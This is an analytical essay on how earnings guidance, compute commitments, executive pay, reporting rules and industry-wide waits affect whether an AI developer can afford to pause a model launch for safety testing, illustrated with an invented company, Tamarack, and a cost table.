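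A company can avoid missing a forecast by not publishing one. Google refused to give quarterly guidance when it listed its shares in 2004 because it worried about losing sight of its long-term goals, according to *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017). Its founders compared managers distracted by short-term targets to a dieter who steps on the scale every half hour.

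In 2018, the investor Warren Buffett and Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase urged all listed companies to consider giving up quarterly forecasts of earnings per share. In a passage Quinto quotes, they complained that companies hold back on technology, hiring and research to meet forecasts that even the weather can affect. A company could follow their advice and still publish an annual revenue forecast, the kind an AI developer seems more likely to give.

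Giving up public guidance is harder than never offering it. In *Is Silence Golden?* (2006), Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal studied 96 US companies that publicly gave up quarterly earnings guidance between October 2000 and January 2006, including 24 that kept annual forecasts. Across the 96 companies, shares fell by an average of 4.8% over the three days around the announcement. They fell furthest at the companies that went on to perform worst, so investors seem to have been right to treat the announcement as a warning.

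Managers often fear that if their company stops giving guidance, analysts will drop it or its share price will become more volatile. Chen and colleagues found neither effect. Analysts' forecasts did become less accurate and more spread out, even though the companies put more information in their earnings releases. Wider disagreement might make a short pause easier. If analysts' estimates for Tamarack, the invented developer with the $20 billion quarter, ran from $19 billion to $21 billion, a result of $19.76 billion would surprise few people. But there would still be a consensus estimate without guidance. Alphabet gives no revenue guidance, and its shares still dropped in October 2026 when its growth was slower than analysts expected.

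There is little sign that companies invest more after they stop giving guidance. *To Guide or Not to Guide?* (Houston, Lev and Tucker, 2010) found no appreciable increase in long-term investment. However, most companies in the study stopped mainly because they were performing poorly, which left them less money to invest, so the study could easily have missed a benefit to healthy companies. A working-paper version also reports that the companies published less about their future and lost analysts, unlike those in Chen's sample. This may be because Houston and his colleagues identified companies from gaps in a database of forecasts, whereas Chen and her co-authors counted only companies that announced the change.

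The COVID-19 pandemic provided a better test, because companies could withdraw guidance in early 2020 without looking weak. *Do Firms Get “Stuck” Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?* (Call, Melessa and Volant, 2024) followed 180 companies that had regularly given quarterly earnings guidance and suspended it that spring. By the end of 2021, 110 had resumed and 70 had not. Companies were more than three times as likely to stop giving guidance as in the previous decade.

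The 70 companies had missed analysts' forecasts more often before the pandemic, and investors had traded their shares more heavily around earnings announcements. Their shares did better than expected over the following year, so the companies were probably not hiding bad news. Trading around their results also became calmer. Call, Melessa and Volant conclude that some companies had been issuing guidance reluctantly because they feared the market's reaction if they stopped.

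Refusing to give guidance is probably easiest before the first forecast, because once a company gives guidance with its results, investors expect it every time. Anthropic may still have that option. A company that already gives guidance could wait for a large competitor to stop first. Coca-Cola stopped in December 2002, and many other companies followed in the next few months. At least 13 of the companies in Chen's study said they were following common practice.

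FCLTGlobal's *Moving Beyond Quarterly Guidance* (2017) recommends that companies replace quarterly guidance with a long-term plan that gives management's outlook for three to five measures tied to the company's strategy. This would ease the pressure on current-quarter results. But if one of those measures is revenue in three years, the plan would make it harder to halt training. If a measure counts users or products, the company could also be tempted to protect that count, as Wells Fargo did.

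### Forecasts that leave room for a delay

A company that wants to keep giving guidance can widen its range. If Tamarack forecast $19.6 billion to $20.4 billion, it could delay its new model by 11 days and still stay within the range. To cover a 90-day delay, it would need a range of $18.5 billion to $21.5 billion. The width of that range is 15% of its midpoint, about the same proportion as in Amazon's guidance for operating income. Analysts would still tend to forecast a result near the middle, so a result at the bottom would disappoint them even though Tamarack had met its forecast.

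Tamarack could also keep a narrow forecast and state that it assumes the model launches on May 18 and that each week of safety testing beyond that date would reduce revenue by about $240 million. If it then delayed by a week and reported $19.76 billion, investors could check that the delay explained the whole shortfall. The disclosure mainly reduces the part of K that comes from suspicion of weak demand. It also helps in court because it is a specific warning.

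Investors would still want an outside evaluator to confirm the reason for the delay. Without that, "revenue excluding safety delays" could become another flattering figure that each company defines for itself. Publishing a launch date also helps competitors, though a company could name a month instead of a day.

A cleaner solution is to forecast only revenue from products already on sale. Tamarack would then forecast $18.5 billion, and a delay to the new model could not make it miss that forecast. Analysts would add their own estimates for the new model, but management would not have promised that revenue. This would not help if Tamarack had to withdraw an existing model. Investors who are paying for rapid growth may also object that the forecast leaves out the product they care about most.

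### Authority, money and consequences

Sharma proposes three tests of whether a company could carry out a pause. The company needs someone with the authority to stop a launch, enough money to sustain the delay, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules.

Sharma wants companies to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. He wants the person responsible and the reasons recorded before the release, even when the chief executive overrides the pause. Anthropic's policy names the officials who judge its risk reports, but he thinks investors should still ask how the company would settle a disagreement among management, the board and the trust.

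Clear authority can give the decision to someone who doesn't personally bear K, such as a safety officer whose bonus doesn't depend on revenue, though it doesn't reduce K itself. But formal power may not survive a serious dispute, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. A written override can also become evidence in a lawsuit, so managers may prefer to persuade the safety officer to withdraw the objection before anyone has to sign.

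For the financial test, Sharma wants the finance chief to estimate the effect of a 90-day delay before any launch. He chose 90 days as a stress test, not as a standard length for a pause. For Tamarack, the estimate would show about $3.1 billion in lost revenue, half of it in the current quarter, and a missed forecast. The board can arrange credit, warn customers or lower the forecast if it learns this in April, but if it first learns on May 7, when it is also considering the testers' report, the need to take each of those steps becomes a reason not to pause.

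Cash reserves reduce K directly. In the Tamarack example, $400 million of the $600 million penalty comes from selling new shares while the price is temporarily low. A company with enough cash can wait for the price to recover. A quarter with no revenue would use up roughly 7% of Anthropic's nearly $250 billion in cash and 10% of OpenAI's $130 billion. Both companies have enough cash for a 90-day delay, although both have promised large sums to suppliers.

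A reserve also has to remain unspent until the company needs it. Managers who see a rival training a larger model will want to spend the money on chips, and shareholders may ask why it isn't being used. A board could set aside a fixed sum for delays, but it could later vote to release the money.

The third test is whether a remedy penalizes releasing too early. Sharma wants any bypassed safeguard reported promptly to the responsible board committee, with a plan to correct the problem and clear consequences for whoever authorized the release. He also advises business customers to negotiate for notice when a developer materially changes its promised protections, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. If enough customers had exit rights, a rushed release could cost Tamarack revenue too. That would offset some of K, but only if customers found out that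 the release had been rushed.

### Compute contracts that allow deferral

A compute commitment makes a pause more expensive because the company must pay for its computers whether or not it uses them. With such a commitment, a 90-day delay costs Tamarack $3.1 billion instead of the $1.5 billion in the original example. A deferral clause would let Tamarack hand back the unused capacity for those 90 days and take it later. If the supplier charged a fee of 10% of the postponed bill, the clause would cost about $150 million and save $1.5 billion.

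This is one of the few remedies that reduce L, so it helps most with long pauses. During a shortage, suppliers might agree to it for a small fee, because they could rent the computers to someone else. They would charge much more if demand were weak. Anthropic's right to pay some of its Broadcom rent in notes is a partial substitute, but the notes carry 9% interest and don't reduce the amount owed.

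Deferral clauses could also encourage commercial delays unrelated to safety. A supplier would probably insist on proof, such as an evaluator's report or a formal board decision, before letting a customer defer. That requirement would be useful in itself, because the company would have to document its reasons at the time.

### Pay that does not depend on launches

Executives may resist a pause that their shareholders could easily afford, because a missed target reduces executives' pay. A board can exclude the effects of an approved safety delay when it calculates bonuses. It can also base more of the bonus on results over several years, so that delaying a launch from May to August matters less.

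In a survey by CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, 85% of the investors surveyed considered management's incentives and pay significantly more important to long-term decisions than a 90-day change in how often companies report. The survey took place before the SEC proposed half-yearly reporting in May 2026. It measured investors' opinions rather than managers' behavior, but the result is consistent with the research on executives' bonuses.

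The protection is incomplete because most executives' wealth is in shares. An executive who holds $500 million of stock loses $25 million on paper if the price falls 5%, whatever the bonus plan excludes. Outsiders may also find it harder to check whether a company has changed how it pays executives, because the SEC has proposed that companies disclose pay for fewer senior officers, according to Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*. The head of a product launch could easily be among those left out.

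### Would half-yearly reports help?

On May 5, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed letting listed companies file one half-yearly report in place of three quarterly ones. Quarterly reporting would remain the default, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting* explains. In its economic analysis, the SEC argues that quarterly reports push managers to favor short-term results over long-term investment, according to a summary by CCMR (2026), a research group on financial regulation. FCLTGlobal supports the change for similar reasons.

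Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) counts more than 200,000 comments on the SEC's semiannual reporting proposal and puts opposition at 99%. Keep It Quarterly urges people to send such comments, so the total partly reflects its own campaigning. Accounting Today's *SEC semiannual reporting proposal clears White House review* notes that the SEC's commissioners must vote again before any rule takes effect. The rule was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), in which four professors argue that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

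The best evidence for the change is old and comes from the period when US companies moved to quarterly reporting. The SEC required annual reports from 1934, half-yearly ones from 1955 and quarterly ones from 1970, while some stock exchanges imposed quarterly reporting earlier. Kraft and colleagues used these different dates to compare companies that had to report more often with companies whose schedule stayed the same. Investment in buildings and equipment fell by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets at the companies that reported more often, and stayed lower for at least five years.

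When companies reported more often, their sales growth and productivity declined along with their investment, which suggests that they gave up worthwhile projects rather than only cutting waste. Investment fell mostly in industries where it takes longer to pay off. Safety research at an AI developer has a similarly slow and uncertain return.

The UK required more frequent reports from 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. In contrast to the previous result, *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2021) found that neither change had much effect on investment. The two results can be reconciled because the UK rule required less. Companies could describe trading conditions in writing, which gave managers no number to hit. Kraft and colleagues cite a finding that 94% of the companies the rule forced to report published statements without quarterly sales and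 earnings figures.

The British study is more informative about guidance. Once companies had to report more often, more of them forecast the coming year's sales or earnings. In one group, the share rose from 28% to 49% (CFA Institute, 2017). If the effect also works in reverse, half-yearly reporting could lead some companies to stop giving guidance. But companies that returned to half-yearly reports after 2014 lost analysts, and the research on workplace injuries suggests that fewer analysts can mean less attention to safety.

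Companies that report half-yearly could also still publish results and forecasts every three months, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (2026) points out. If Tamarack did switch to half-yearly forecasts, a week's delay would cost it about 0.6% of forecast revenue instead of 1.2%, and it would have more time to make up the shortfall. A launch planned for late June would still face the same deadline.

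Paul Polman stopped quarterly reports at the consumer goods company Unilever in 2009. He later said that its managers no longer discussed "whether to postpone the launch of a brand by a month or two" to meet quarterly commitments. Managers were tempted to delay launches in a weak quarter because a new soap or ice cream costs money at first. Quarterly pressure on AI companies works in the opposite direction, since a new model can bring in revenue within days and managers are therefore tempted to release it sooner.

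### Legal protection and required disclosure

Congress or the SEC could widen the safe harbor, which already shields many forecasts from private lawsuits. For Tamarack, this could remove at most the $100 million of expected legal costs from K, leaving $500 million. It would also weaken investors' protection against false reassurance. It might lead companies to issue more forecasts, since Call, Melessa and Volant report that guidance became more common after the 1995 law that created the current safe harbor.

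A narrower protection would suit the problem better. The law could shield a company that promptly discloses a worrying test result, even if later tests show that the model was safe. Managers would then have less reason to wait for certainty before telling investors about a possible delay.

Several critics want companies to disclose more about safety. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its prospectus, covering harm to people who are not its shareholders. The idea draws partly on a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled in a project with Oxfam. The statement would explain who checks the AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. His main concern is everyday harm, such as errors by fraud-detection software, but the question of whether checkers have enough time, records and authority also applies to the people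 who test a new model.

Voluntary promises have left large gaps. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators drawn from promises the companies had made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. Judged only on what they had published by the end of 2024, OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13% and the average company 53%. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%.

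A low score might mean that a company kept its promise without saying so, which is especially likely for security measures. But it also shows how little outsiders could verify. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that specify what evidence would show they had been met, and public reports on what the company has done. A promise to pause would likewise need to name a test, a threshold and a date by which the company must publish the result.

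However, more disclosure could make pauses harder. If companies had to announce every delay immediately, some investors would sell before they understood the reason, and managers might avoid calling anything a pause. A disclosure rule that covers only pauses would also penalize cautious companies, because those that released risky models without pausing would have nothing to announce.

The rule would work better if it instead required a company to report each case in which its testers recommended a delay, along with what it decided. Releasing a model against their advice would then also attract attention, and investors could see that a delay was not an excuse for poor sales. But testers' warnings would have greater consequences, so managers would have a stronger motive to prevent them from being written down. Regulators could reduce that problem by letting outside evaluators report directly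 to them. They could also withhold details that would help attackers.

Disclosure can therefore increase or reduce the pressure to launch. Publishing revenue more often gives managers more deadlines, but explaining the reasons for a delay publicly helps investors tell caution from weakness.

### A wait for every developer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he outlined a law for the leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

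A delay that applies to every company costs each one less, because customers can't switch to a rival's newer model. Suppose a 90-day delay costs Tamarack $3.1 billion in revenue, two-thirds of it from sales lost to rivals with newer models. If the rivals had to wait too, Tamarack would eventually recover those sales and lose only about $1 billion. The delay would also be more likely to prevent harm, since no competitor could release a similar model in the meantime.

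But most of the recovered money would arrive after June 30, so Tamarack would still report $18.5 billion for the quarter, against a forecast of $20 billion. A shared pause can therefore make a company miss its forecast by as much as pausing alone would.

Investors would probably be more forgiving, because they would know the cause. By late June 2020, more than 40% of S&P 500 companies had withdrawn their guidance, and Call, Melessa and Volant cite two studies that found no negative market reaction. After the first such wait, companies could also allow for another in their forecasts. Suppliers would be less accommodating, because if every developer wanted to defer its computing bills at once, few other customers would want the idle machines.

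The wait in Amodei's plan would slow work on a finished model's successor but would not necessarily delay the finished model's sale, so it would mostly affect revenue a year or more later. It therefore threatens long-range projections, such as Amazon's for 2027 and 2028, more than quarterly forecasts. The power to block training is less predictable, because the government could use it against one company while its competitors continued.

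David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could bear a 90-day wait more easily than a smaller developer with a few months of cash, and if every developer waits equally long, the leaders keep their lead. Applying the law only to the leading developers would spare most start-ups, but not a company trying to catch up with the leaders. The wait would give established companies a real advantage, but it could still reduce the danger.

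Tsoy found that minimum safety rules can increase safety investment but might drive a developer out if they are too strict, which gives some support to both sides. Laufer and colleagues, using an earlier model that he discusses, found that weak safety rules could backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs and competition. Neither result is about catastrophes or compulsory waits.

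Companies that agreed among themselves to a delay could break competition law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

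A law would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than agreeing with one another. It would still not bind developers outside the reach of US law. If those developers caught up during the delay, the companies would again lose some sales, and the delay would be less likely to prevent harm.

### Cost, enforcement and the length of the pause

The table applies the remedies to Tamarack, assuming that it must pay its computing bills during a delay, that K is $600 million, and that the company would bear a quarter of the cost of a $200 billion disaster. The last two columns show how likely a delay must be to avert the disaster for Tamarack to choose it on financial grounds. A lower figure means pausing is easier.

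| Remedy | Main cost | Who could enforce it | 7 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | No one | 1.7% | 7.3% |
| No guidance | Less accurate estimates | The company | 0.5–1.7% | 6.1–7.3% |
| Range with $400 million of room | Less precise forecast | The company | 0.5% | 7.3% |
| Forecast of existing products only | Investors learn less | The company | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Enough cash to avoid selling shares | Idle money | The board | 0.9% | 6.5% |
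| Deferral of computing bills for a 10% fee | The fee | Courts, under the contract | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Full protection from lawsuits | Weaker rights for investors | Courts | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Required wait for all developers | Slower development | The government | Not applicable | 2.0% |

The estimate for giving no guidance is a range because it is uncertain how harshly investors would treat a missed consensus estimate. The row for existing products assumes that investors would not penalize a miss at all. The last row assumes that investors do not blame Tamarack for the wait and that Tamarack recovers two-thirds of the lost sales.

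Changing the forecast is the most cost-effective remedy for short delays because it costs little and removes most of the obstacle to another week of testing. But a company can return to narrow, ambitious guidance at any time, and investors may reward it for doing so. For a 90-day delay, changing the guidance makes little difference because lost sales and computing bills account for most of the cost. Deferral clauses help more, and a company can negotiate them before it knows of any danger.

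Rules on authority and pay do not appear in the table because they change who decides, or what that person stands to lose, but not the company's costs. They could matter most in close decisions. A board can adopt both at its next meeting, but investors would need an outside check to know whether it had followed them.
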